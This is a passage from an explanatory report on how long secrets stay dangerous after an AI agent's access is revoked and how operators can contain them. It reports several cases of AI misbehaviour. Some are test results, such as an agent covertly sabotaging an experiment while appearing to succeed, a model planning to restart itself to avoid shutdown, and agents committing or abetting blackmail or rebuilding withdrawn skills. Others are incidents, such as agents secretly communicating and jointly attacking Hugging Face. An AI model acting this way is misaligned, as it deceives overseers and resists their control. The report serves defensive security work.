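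### Whether an agent weighs its options like this

Axelrod and Iliev's formula describes a holder who has a goal and compares what they could achieve by using a secret now or later. Whether a particular AI agent fits this description has to be tested, and the evidence is mixed.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that seemed to weigh stealth and timing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent that objected to an experiment due to start at 22:00. It reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it, so it used a weakness it had found in the software to make the experiment do nothing while appearing to succeed. It interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The Chinese news site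 环球网 reports in *OpenAI曝出内部测试异常* (2026) that an OpenAI model in internal testing planned to restart itself after learning that it would be shut down.

Sutradhar and Roger's results fit the formula less well. A goal-directed agent should resist shutdown more when it has a goal that shutdown would block. They gave their retrained Qwen model four goals, and only the one that told it to put results above ethics raised the rate of blackmail, from 11 of 60 runs with no goal to 23 of 60. With the other three goals combined, it blackmailed in 19 of 180 runs, a lower rate than with no goal. The model seems to have been following the tone of its instructions more than calculating how to protect a goal.

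An operator can't rely on that, because an agent without goals of its own can still serve someone else's goals. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. The user then takes the holder's place in the formula. If employees hear on Monday that an agent will lose access to the personnel files on Friday, anyone who wants something from those files has four days to ask the agent for it.

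## What remains in an agent system after access is revoked

After an agent loses access to personnel files, it may still answer questions about them from copies it has made. If it copied a password, the operator can cancel the password and ignore the copy. But nobody can cancel a diagnosis or a hazardous method, so the operator has to find any copies of those.

### Where the copies are

Suppose an agent that plans work shifts reads a personnel file showing that an employee has epilepsy. The file's text enters the agent's *context*, which is everything the language model receives when it produces its next output. The server running the model also stores intermediate results for that text in a key-value cache, to avoid processing it again at every step. When the context gets long, the agent's software replaces the older parts with a summary, which might mention that the employee can't work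 nights for medical reasons.

The agent may then plan a change to the schedule, save a note in its long-term memory, and explain the change to another agent or an outside scheduling firm. The operator's logs record most of this. If someone later trains a model on those logs, the diagnosis can also enter the model's *weights*, the numbers that hold what a model has learned.

| Place | How long a copy lasts by default | What removes it | How to check |
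|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the session ends or the software drops the text | Restarting without the file | Compare the agent's behaviour with that of an agent that never read the file |
| Cached computation | Until the server needs the space or a time limit passes | Discarding everything computed since the secret arrived | Seldom possible from outside; ask whoever runs the server |
| Summaries and plans | As long as the session or memory that holds them | Writing them again without the secret | Look for consequences of the secret as well as its wording |
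| Long-term memory | Indefinitely | Deleting the record and everything written from it, or destroying the encryption keys | Give a separate model the surviving records and ask for the secret |
| Logs and backups | Until the operator's retention limit, if there is one | Deletion or destroying the keys | Restore a backup and search it |
| Other agents | As long as their own contexts and memories | Cleaning each agent in turn | Trace the messages between agents |
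| Outside services | As long as the recipient chooses | Only the recipient can delete it | Ask for confirmation, which the operator can't verify |
| Weights | As long as anyone keeps the model | Going back to a version from before the training | Train the model on related text and see how fast the knowledge returns |

Time limits for caches, logs and outside services differ between providers and contracts, so an operator has to look them up. Even a careful cleanup can easily miss something. If the operator has a 95% chance of fully cleaning each of the eight places, and the chances are independent, the chance that a copy survives somewhere is still 34%.

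### Forgetting in a running session

Ordinary chatbots can keep using information that users have tried to erase. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact they had told it, and the fact came up again in the next exchange. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but used it again because the chat history still contained it. Google's Gemini lets users delete single messages, but its later replies can still reveal their contents.

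Giving the model less context doesn't solve the problem. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model could see only the last five messages, and the user had mentioned living in Paris in message 1. The model could see message 1 when it wrote message 4, and message 4 when it wrote message 8, so message 8 revealed the city even though message 1 was no longer in view. To be safe, an operator has to treat anything the model wrote with the secret or an earlier possible copy in view as another possible copy.

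*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of making an agent forget something mid-session. In 280 simulated sessions, an agent learned a piece of information and used it in an answer, and often in a summary or plan. The team then applied each method and gave the agent a new task. In a smaller set of sessions, they also asked six probing questions, such as what the agent had been told to forget.

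A further test measured influence that the agent never stated. The agent chose between two similar suppliers after a user withdrew an objection to one of them. An agent that had never seen the objection avoided that supplier 32% of the time, so a higher rate shows that the objection still had an effect.

| Method | Leaked in the new task | Leaked under any probing question | Avoided the supplier | Tokens reprocessed |
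|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | Not reported | 100% | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| Delete the source text but keep summaries and plans | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% | 200 |
| Remove the secret's wording everywhere and rebuild | 0% | Not reported | 100% | 220 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 32% | 133 |
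| Full reset | 0% | 0% | 32% | 1,235 |

The ranges cover three sets of tasks. A token is a word or part of a word. Deleting the memory record made no difference, because the session already contained the information in other forms. Telling the agent to forget worked in one set of tasks, but only because none of those tasks called for the information. Removing the exact wording was enough to pass any check that searches for text, but the agent had paraphrased the objection in its notes and still acted on it every time.

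A full reset restarts the session from the beginning without the secret. It is stronger than deleting a record because it discards the whole session, including copies of the secret that nobody knew existed and that deletion would miss. The agent then produces new summaries and plans from its inputs, which must also be free of the secret. If the restarted agent loads old long-term memory that contains the diagnosis, it will have the diagnosis again.

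*Selective replay*, the method Yao and colleagues propose, gives the same result as a reset but takes less work. During the session, the software records which inputs each answer, summary and plan came from, and regularly marks points it can return to. When someone asks the agent to forget a secret, the software finds the step when the secret arrived and restores the session to just before it. It then feeds in the later inputs again without the secret, so the agent writes new answers and plans. Tools that affect the outside world run only in simulation during the replay, so the agent doesn't send the same email twice.

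The steps before the secret arrived are exactly what an agent that never saw it would have produced, so they don't need to be redone. If a session has T steps and the secret arrived at step τ, the software has to redo T − τ + 1 steps. If the secret arrived at step 31 of 40, for example, the software redoes 10 steps instead of 40. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can always do better without knowing which parts of the later work the secret influenced.

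In the tests, selective replay reprocessed 133 tokens, about a ninth of the 1,235 reprocessed by a full reset. Most of that reduction came from reusing cached work from before the secret, which by itself cut the reset to 202 tokens. The further drop to 133 depended on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the secret. The test software had perfect information about this, and half of the later steps were unrelated. A real operator would have less information, and if all the later work depends on the secret, there is no further reduction.

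Cutting only the secret out of the cache still left up to 93% of sessions leaking in tests, because the model had computed the surrounding entries while reading the secret. The cut also damaged the agent's later behaviour more than leaving the cache unchanged did.

The experiments used small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) in short sessions. The mathematical guarantee is more general, but it assumes that the later inputs would have been the same without the secret. This assumption is reasonable for a tool's output, which the software can reproduce, but a person who saw a different answer might have asked a different next question.

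### What long-term memory keeps

Many agents save notes that outlast the session. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, they usually "forget" old records by ranking them lower, so the records come up less often but the right query still finds them. Some systems let users delete a record they can see but keep the summaries written from it. Copies also survive in shared stores, audit records and the lessons agents write for themselves, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026).

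Shen and colleagues tested what happens when a memory system keeps an old record but marks it as no longer valid. They gave five systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) an old company rule and the rule that replaced it. In eight of the nine scenarios, the old rule permitted something the new one forbade, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, deleting backups after a suspected breach, or letting one person transfer up to $1 million. The ninth used a stored instruction to grant access. An agent then asked the memory system an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran the agent on nine models from six companies, including GPT-5.5, Grok-4 and Kimi-K2.6, with ten trials per scenario.

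No system enforced revocation by default when it learned of the change from ordinary text. Mem0, langmem and cognee never marked the old rule as invalid. Zep marked it in six of nine scenarios but didn't expose the mark to the program using the memory. Graphiti marked it in four, and by default it returns marked records along with valid ones.

The results were better when the researchers recorded the change directly in each system's own format, which Zep doesn't allow. Langmem and cognee deleted the old rule, and mem0 kept it but didn't return it. Graphiti, and mem0 with its filter switched off, returned the old rule every time and ranked it above its replacement. In those two set-ups, agents took the unsafe action in 43% of 1,620 trials. A filter that withheld marked records reduced this to zero.

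The filter stopped working reliably once an agent had written down its own conclusion. When the researchers saved an unsafe decision as a new record in Graphiti, later agents repeated it in 72% to 83% of runs, even though the filter removed the old rule. When they passed unsafe decisions through Graphiti's normal intake, Graphiti kept only 12% of them, and 8% to 13% of runs were unsafe.

A second agent was a poor check on the first if both used the same memory. After one agent had acted on the old rule, a reviewer that was asked a separate question and didn't know the first agent's reasoning chose the same unsafe action 96% of the time. When the first agent saved no record of its decision, the reviewer still did so 82% of the time, because it also found the old rule. Filtering what every agent read from memory prevented the unsafe action in both cases.

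These experiments bear on secrets only indirectly. They tested whether agents follow outdated rules, not whether they reveal confidential facts, and a secret usually has no newer version for the system to use instead. But they do show that marking an entry in a database restricts nothing unless every program that reads the database enforces the mark. Even a perfect filter leaves the text in the database, where it can be read again if someone turns the filter off.

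### Deleting a memory and everything written from it

Deleting text removes more than marking it does, but the text may survive in summaries, unused parts of the database file, and backups. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) also reports that when version 2.2.1 of mem0 deletes a memory, it copies the text into a history table.

The team planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a model write memories from the conversations. After ordinary deletion, someone with all the files and the current encryption keys could recover 70 of the 71. Encrypting each record with its own key, then destroying the key to the original message, still left 67 recoverable, mostly because the model had copied the secrets into other records.

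The team's system, Linera, prevented all 71 recoveries. It derives the key for each memory from the keys of everything the model could see when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to one message therefore makes all memories written from it, directly or through other memories, unreadable without anyone having to find them. This also works on old backups.

But the system deletes a lot of harmless material. A memory written from *f* earlier messages becomes unreadable if the operator forgets any one of them. If the operator forgets a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is about

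(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are forgotten, a memory written from 130 messages has a 27% chance of surviving, and one written from four messages has a 96% chance. The measured results were close: forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. An agent that takes notes from small pieces of text is therefore much easier to clean up later. The operator has to set up the encryption before the agent reads anything sensitive, and the encryption doesn't protect against someone who copied the keys before the deletion.

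Even after a message and everything derived from it are deleted, the remaining messages can be enough to work out the secret it contained. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2026) placed 456 secrets in simulated conversations averaging about 2,900 messages. Other messages gave evidence for each secret without stating it. For example, a contract might name a firm, a public filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse, which together reveal a conflict of interest.

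The study tested five kinds of memory with four models. After the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it were deleted, a model given the remaining relevant records could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. A model then chose ten more messages to delete from 20 candidates. Between 39% and 76% of the secrets remained recoverable, although five well-chosen deletions would have been enough to make any one of them unrecoverable. This was mainly because the search for candidates often missed the messages that needed deleting, which didn't resemble the deletion request.

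The same experiment shows why asking the agent is a poor way to check whether information is gone. In the simplest memory system, the agent answered only 8% to 11% of the questions after this cleanup using its own search. The same model answered 41% to 46% when the researchers gave it the relevant surviving records. The agent's search had missed information that a differently worded question might find. An operator should therefore test the surviving records directly, though finding the relevant ones is harder without the researchers' labels.

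Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to leave clues from which it could be worked out, so their percentages don't apply to secrets in general. A random access key leaves no such clues, but a diagnosis might if the agent's records still contain hospital appointments, a change of shifts and a question about driving.

### Rebuilding a skill after its removal

Operators may also want to withdraw a *skill*, which is a small program, tool description or set of instructions that lets an agent perform a task. Removing a skill from the agent's list doesn't delete old copies of the program, records of past tasks or notes on how it worked.

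*OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could rebuild a withdrawn skill from such leftovers. Its benchmark has 88 cases in a closed test environment with dummy data. A case counts as a success only if the skill becomes usable or permanent again, for example as a saved program or a new entry in the tool list. With no defence, rebuilding succeeded in all 88 cases. Because the benchmark includes only cases with suitable leftovers, this shows that rebuilding is possible when enough material remains, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

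The defence first removes known leftovers from six places, including files, memory and records of past tasks. It then tracks material derived from the withdrawn skill and checks any attempt to save, register or run it. With the defence in place, only 10 of the 88 cases succeeded, and all 64 ordinary tasks still worked. The defence also lowered the success rate on a separate set of harmless tasks that resembled rebuilding a skill, from 84% to 74%.

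The reduction from 88 successful rebuilds to 10 may overstate the protection. The final defence and an earlier version each blocked 13 of the 160 test cases, but the earlier version left 66 successful rebuilds. The main difference was that the final version flagged 73 cases for review, while the earlier one flagged nine. Shan and colleagues say such flags aren't evidence of what the defence would stop in real use. An operator can rely more on the simpler finding that an agent can still restore a skill after it is removed from the list.

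### Secrets in the weights

Using a model doesn't normally change its weights, so reading the diagnosis doesn't store it there. Training a model on the agent's logs can. *Machine unlearning* tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

An agent can also keep the same knowledge in memory or get it back through a tool such as web search. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested all three routes with two models that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. They used three unlearning methods to remove the facts about ten of them, then gave the models a memory store, a search tool, or both. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one.

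In five of six combinations, adding memory raised the models' scores on authors they were supposed to have forgotten. For one version of Qwen3-8B, unlearning had cut the score from 43.6% to 16.8%, and memory brought it back to 30.1%. Memory may simply have helped the models write better answers, rather than recover forgotten knowledge. It also raised their scores on authors they were supposed to remember, and according to a caption in the paper, the memory store held nothing about the forgotten author.

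The search tool lowered the scores on both groups of authors, partly because the models used it badly or gave no answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent can recover forgotten facts through search, though unlearning wouldn't prevent this if the facts are online. It shows more reliably that the score of a model by itself was a poor guide to the score of the whole agent.

Unlearned knowledge also tends to return quickly with more training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on small sets of related text can restore it. One explanation is that common unlearning methods teach the model not to express the knowledge but leave most of it in the weights, so small changes to the weights can bring it back.

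Keeping knowledge out of the training data works better than treating the model after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone make weapons, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the remaining data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation and caused no measured loss of other abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models treated after training. Earlier methods had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

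Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They removed medical documents from the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on everything:

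| Method, in a model with about 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents and suppressing during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression multiplied the text needed for relearning by about 20, and its advantage over filtering grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the training text, so someone with the weights and a modest collection of medical articles could undo the suppression. These figures can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a different test of relearning.

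Both experiments dealt with whole fields of knowledge, not with one employee's diagnosis. For a company that trains models on its own data, the practical lesson is to remove sensitive records from the logs before training. If it has already trained on them, it can discard that model and retrain from the version it started with, which is usually much cheaper than building a new model. It also has to delete any copies of the discarded model.

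Filtering also can't stop a model from using information someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the context, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore doesn't protect against a hazardous method that is still in the agent's memory.

### Copies outside the operator's systems

Neither deletion nor a full reset affects what the agent has already sent elsewhere. If it emailed the diagnosis to the scheduling firm, restarting the agent doesn't remove the email. The firm may have backed it up, and its own agent may have summarised it. Yao and colleagues exclude actions already completed outside the system from their guarantee, and Ameur and colleagues note that no way of storing memories can erase copies sent out before the deletion.

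When a company rents a model instead of running its own, the agent's context is also held outside the company's systems. The provider receives the personnel file as part of a request, and the provider's settings and contract determine how long it keeps the text and any cached computation. Deleting the company's own logs, even on the same day, does not affect the provider's logs.

An operator can ask each recipient to delete its copy, but can seldom check that it did. The operator can still cut the agent off from those services so that the agent can't fetch the information back. This makes the agent less likely to have a usable copy, but the recipient still knows about the diagnosis.

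## Deciding what an agent may see and how long to contain it

An operator has much more control over a secret before an agent reads it than afterwards. For each item, the operator can withhold it, let the agent use it through a service that never reveals it, show a reduced version, show it late, or show it in full and shorten its useful life.

### Five choices and the secrets they suit

If an agent never sees an item, there is nothing to contain, so withholding suits information that never expires and could do great harm. Suppose the company scores the hazardous method at 500, compared with 100 for the access key. If an agent reads the method and a careful deletion leaves a 10% chance that a copy survives, the method permanently adds 50 to the residual leverage. To bring that below 10, the operator would have to be more than 98% sure that no copy was left.

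Credentials are better suited to brokered use, in which a separate service holds the secret and acts for the agent. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* gives the example of an assistant that sends notifications to phones. A developer puts the notification service's key in the model's instructions so the model can send it with each message. Anyone whose text reaches the model, including whoever wrote a document it retrieves, can then try to make it reveal the key. In the corrected version, the model chooses the phone and the wording, and ordinary code fetches the key and sends the message. The operator can later revoke the agent's access to this service without replacing the key, because the model never received it.

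Auth0, which sells identity software, adds that the key can safely sit on the same machine as the agent as long as it stays out of the model's context. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, disagrees in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), saying that a vault on the agent's own machine only moves the secret. Whether the key is safe there depends on whether the agent can search the machine. A coding agent with a terminal often can, but a model that can only call a few fixed functions can't.

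A broker also doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it has. Thakker warns that a broker that attaches credentials to every request will do whatever a hijacked agent asks. The broker needs a list of permitted destinations and a separate identity for each agent.

Brokers can handle information as well as keys. For example, a scheduling service could read the personnel file and tell the agent only whether an employee can work a particular shift. But the agent can still learn more by combining answers. If it asks about every shift for a month, it will notice that one employee can never work nights, and may guess why.

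A reduced version gives the agent only part of a record. For the employee with epilepsy, it could include "no night shifts" but not the diagnosis. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests masking personal details automatically before any text reaches the model. But models can often identify people from the details that remain, so it is safer to start with an empty record and add only what the task requires. Reduced versions work poorly for bugs, because an agent may be able to find the bug again from just the name of the affected file.

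Delaying an agent's access to a secret works when the secret stops being sensitive before the agent needs it. An agent that will answer staff questions about a merger can read the plan on the day of the announcement, and an agent that writes release notes can read about a security bug once every machine has the fix. Delay doesn't help if the agent's job is to prepare the merger or fix the bug.

In those cases the operator has to show the item and try to shorten its life. This is easiest with credentials, yet companies often neglect it. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes how intruders stole tokens that connected a chat agent called Drift to its customers' other services. Many of the tokens were months old but still worked when the intruders used them in August 2025. The theft exposed more than 700 organisations. On average, a stolen token with a four-month lifetime stays usable for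 two months after the theft, compared with five minutes for a token with a ten-minute lifetime.

| What ends the secret | First choice | If the agent needs more |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer cancels it (keys, tokens) | Brokered use | A token that expires when the task does |
| Others find or fix it (bugs) | Show it after every machine has the fix | Report it to the vendor first, then show it to an agent that can't reach the vulnerable machines |
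| An event overtakes it (plans) | Show it after the event | Show the parts the task requires to an agent that can't contact outsiders |
| It becomes known to competitors (trading signals, trade secrets) | Brokered use, so that the agent sees results but not the method | Show one part of the method |
| Nothing, or only death (personal records) | A reduced version, or a service that answers set questions | Show the record in a single session with no long-term memory |
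| Nothing (hazardous methods) | Withhold it | Have a person do the work |

An encrypted file belongs in the row for its contents, since someone may eventually decrypt it.

### What current guidance says about time

In official guidance on agents, most time limits apply to access and credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns against giving agents long-lived keys and says a short-lived agent should have short-lived credentials. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, released a list of the ten main risks for AI agents in December 2025. The identity company Descope quotes OWASP's advice to "issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task". NIST followed with ten design tenets in October 2026, which say an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. A practice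 guide is still to come.

The OpenID Foundation maintains standards for signing in online. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes, and reports that members have seen tokens that last four months in real deployments. Under its principle of *zero standing privilege*, an agent has no lasting permissions and receives each one only when a task requires it. Beyond credentials, the foundation warns that agents' memory persists across sessions and can carry sensitive data into places nobody controls.

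*Back to the Future* doesn't consider how long information stays useful after an agent has read it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper for the same NIST project, doesn't either, although it asks how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. A reader did raise the point in a comment under *Back to the Future*, writing that revocation has to reach data already delivered. The reader was promoting a product that supposedly does this.

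An operator can therefore take the first row of the table almost directly from the guidance, but has to work out much of the rest. Both NIST and the OpenID Foundation recommend giving each agent its own identity instead of letting it use a person's login, which helps with every row. The foundation's members report that private equity firms have let AI assistants sign in under a partner's name to examine possible mergers. The log shows only the partner's name, so if the firm later revokes the assistant's access, it can't tell what the assistant read.

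Both organisations also warn that people who have to approve many requests start approving them without reading them. An operator should therefore decide in advance how to handle each category of information and keep individual approvals for exceptions.

### Working out the containment period for five items

In a variation on the earlier example, the company's agent read an access key, a bug report, a merger plan and a personnel file, but the company withheld the hazardous method. It has scored the harm each item could do and will accept a residual leverage of 10.

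| Item | Harm | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | 100 | The company rotates it at once |
| Bug | 80 | Half-life of 3.4 months, as for the serious Windows bugs |
| Merger plan | 60 | Ends with the announcement on day 90 |
| Personnel file | 40 | Doesn't decay |
| Hazardous method | Not scored | The agent never saw it |

At revocation, the total is 100 + 80 + 60 + 40 = 280. Rotating the key reduces it to 180, provided the agent didn't use the key to create other keys.

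The file is better left out for now. After t months the bug contributes 80 × 2^(−t/3.4), which halves every 3.4 months. Falling from 80 to 10 takes three halvings, or 10.2 months. The plan will have ended long before then, so containment takes about ten months.

With the file included, the total never falls below 40, which is four times the level the company accepts, however long it waits.

Suppose the company then deletes every copy of the file it can find and estimates a 10% chance that one survives. The file now contributes 40 × 0.1 = 4, so the bug can contribute at most 6. The bug's contribution takes log₂(80/6) = 3.74 half-lives, or 12.7 months, to fall from 80 to 6, so containment lasts about 13 months.

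If the same deletion also covers the bug report and the plan, the bug report starts at 8, the plan at 6 and the file at 4, for a total of 18. The total stays above 10 until the announcement because the plan and the file alone add up to 10. On day 90 the plan drops out and the bug report is down to 4.3, which makes the total 8.3. Containment ends that day, or later if the announcement is delayed.

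| Months since revocation | Total with nothing deleted | Total with the file deleted | Total with all three deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 144 | 18 |
| Just before the announcement | 143 | 107 | 14.3 |
| Just after the announcement | 83 | 47 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 64 | 28 | 6.4 |
| 10.2 | 50 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 12.7 | 46 | 10 | 4.6 |

The bug's half-life is the least certain time in the calculation, so the next table repeats the calculation with other half-lives from the evidence on software bugs. The chance that a copy survives deletion is still 10%.

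| Half-life of the bug | Where it might apply | Without the file | File deleted | All three deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 months | Low estimate for serious Windows bugs | 8 months | 10 months | 90 days |
| 3.4 months | Main estimate | 10 months | 13 months | 90 days |
| 4.7 months | High estimate | 14 months | 18 months | 90 days |
| 8 months | Slower fixes in widely used software | 24 months | 30 months | About 100 days |
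| 4.8 years | Software that few people examine | 14 years | 18 years | 2 years |

The containment period grows in proportion to the half-life unless the bug report is deleted. If it is, the half-life hardly matters except when the software is neglected. The harm score has less effect. Doubling the bug's score from 80 to 160 would add one half-life, or 3.4 months.

The result depends much more on how well the deletion works. If only the file is deleted and the chance of a surviving copy is 5%, containment takes 11 months. At 20% it takes 18 months, and at 25% it never ends, because the file alone then contributes 10.

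A 10% chance is also hard to achieve. If you are 95% sure of each of the eight places where a copy may survive, there is still a 34% chance of missing at least one, and the file would then contribute 13.5 permanently. Getting the overall chance down to 10% requires nearly 99% certainty about each place.

### What to do during the containment period

The company can act to lower the total rather than wait for it to fall. It should first stop the agent from acting and from reading anything new, then rotate the key and cancel everything the agent created with that key. The OpenID Foundation recommends a kill switch that can revoke one agent's identity without affecting the person it works for or other agents.

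The bug needs a patch. If the company reports the bug and the patch reaches every machine after four months, the bug's term drops to zero at that point. If the file is also deleted, the total would be 4, and containment would end after four months instead of 13.

The company should also warn the people the agent could harm, including outsiders such as the other company in the merger, so they can watch for fraud or disclose an embarrassing fact before the agent does. If the warning halves the harm the file could do, the containment period with the file deleted falls from 12.7 months to 11.3.

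In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for AI developers whose agents break out of their controls during training or testing. The practices include notifying the government and confirming containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed.

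The company may be able to change the plan. If it has deleted all three items, bringing the announcement forward to any date after about six weeks would end containment on that date. Few boards would move a merger for this reason alone, but they might change a price or negotiating position that the agent has seen.

The company also has to reset the agent, clean its memory and other stores, and limit what its successors can read. A new agent that starts with the old one's notes may learn about the bug and the merger on its first day. Thakker adds that an attacker may have had the old agent write an instruction into its memory, a shared configuration file or a reply template, where the next session could read it and continue the attack. The company therefore needs to clean everything the agent could write to before another agent uses it.

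Other agents may also need to be revoked and reset. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had set up a way to communicate, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Around 700 then took part in the attack, and the agents shared access information with one another. Revoking and resetting only the agent that first found a credential would have left the others able to use it.

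Before lifting the restrictions, the company should replace its estimates with direct observations. It can test whether the bug still works on its machines and check that the announcement took place. If the bug is still open after 13 months, its S goes back to 1, however low the survival curve's estimate was.

### Objections to rules based on shelf life

*Least privilege*, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task requires, doesn't account for how long information stays useful after access ends. Entro Security's *Practical Takeaways from the OWASP Securing Agentic Apps Guide* describes temporary access as "least privilege in time", which extends the rule to how long the access lasts. The rule is enough for anything the agent has no need to see, such as the hazardous method. But suppose a task requires both a key and a personnel file for one hour. Least privilege withdraws both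 when the hour is up. By then the key can be useless, while the file will be useful for decades. The operator therefore has a reason to look for a reduced version of the file, even though the task would justify showing all of it.

Least privilege also assumes that the operator knows what the task requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it to agents whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. An operator who isn't sure what an agent will need can be more generous with information that expires soon.

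Many shelf lives are guesses. In the worked case, the low and high estimates for Windows bugs give containment periods of 8 and 14 months without the file, and the harm scores are matters of judgement too. This uncertainty is a good reason not to release an agent automatically on the calculated date. It matters less for deciding what to do first, because the company should rotate the key, delete the file and withhold the method at any half-life in the table. An operator who relies on revocation alone is also guessing, because they are assuming that everything the agent knows became useless the day its access was revoked.

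Withholding lasting information makes some agents less useful. Giving an agent a reduced version of a record works when the operator knows the questions in advance, as with shift planning. It works badly for investigating a harassment complaint, because it may not be clear which parts of a personnel file matter until the agent has read them all. The company could give that job to a separate agent that has no long-term memory and can't contact outsiders, then discard the session when the investigation ends. That agent would still be somewhat less useful, because it couldn't learn from one case to the next. For a few tasks, showing the full record will be worth a small permanent addition to residual leverage.

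Adding up the scores of individual secrets misses what someone could do with several of them together. In the worked case, suppose the personnel file shows that an executive negotiating the merger has gambling debts. Someone with both the file and the merger plan could pressure the executive during the talks. If the company scores this added risk at 50, it can enter the pair as another item in the sum, which raises the total after rotating the key from 180 to 230.

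If a pair of items is useful only while both parts are, it stops being useful as soon as either part does. This pair expires at the announcement, so it makes the first 90 days more dangerous but doesn't change any of the containment periods. A pair of long-lasting items, such as two personnel files that together reveal an affair, is worse because it stays dangerous for as long as both items do.

Scoring every combination is impractical, since 100 items make 4,950 pairs. Thakker instead suggests a simpler check of whether the agent has private data, reads content from people the company doesn't control, and can send data out. A single malicious email could make an agent with all three leak data. An operator can apply this check before granting access.

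The sum also averages over outcomes that may be very different. When one deletion covers the bug, the plan and the file, it may well remove all three or none of them. The total of 8.3 on day 90 could then mean a 90% chance that nothing remains and a 10% chance that 83 remains. An operator who couldn't tolerate 83 should limit the worst case as well as the average.

A goal-directed agent may also use a secret sooner if it will soon expire, because the agent has less reason to save it. This risk arises when the agent knows the expiry is near and can still act. There is no such risk with a secret the agent never held, and the risk is small for a key that the operator replaces after cutting the agent off. Before reporting a bug, an operator should block the agent's access to the vulnerable machines, and should also keep the agent from seeing the correspondence with the vendor. But a company can't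 hide the date of a merger from an agent that is helping to plan it, so the company should watch that agent most closely in the last days before the announcement.
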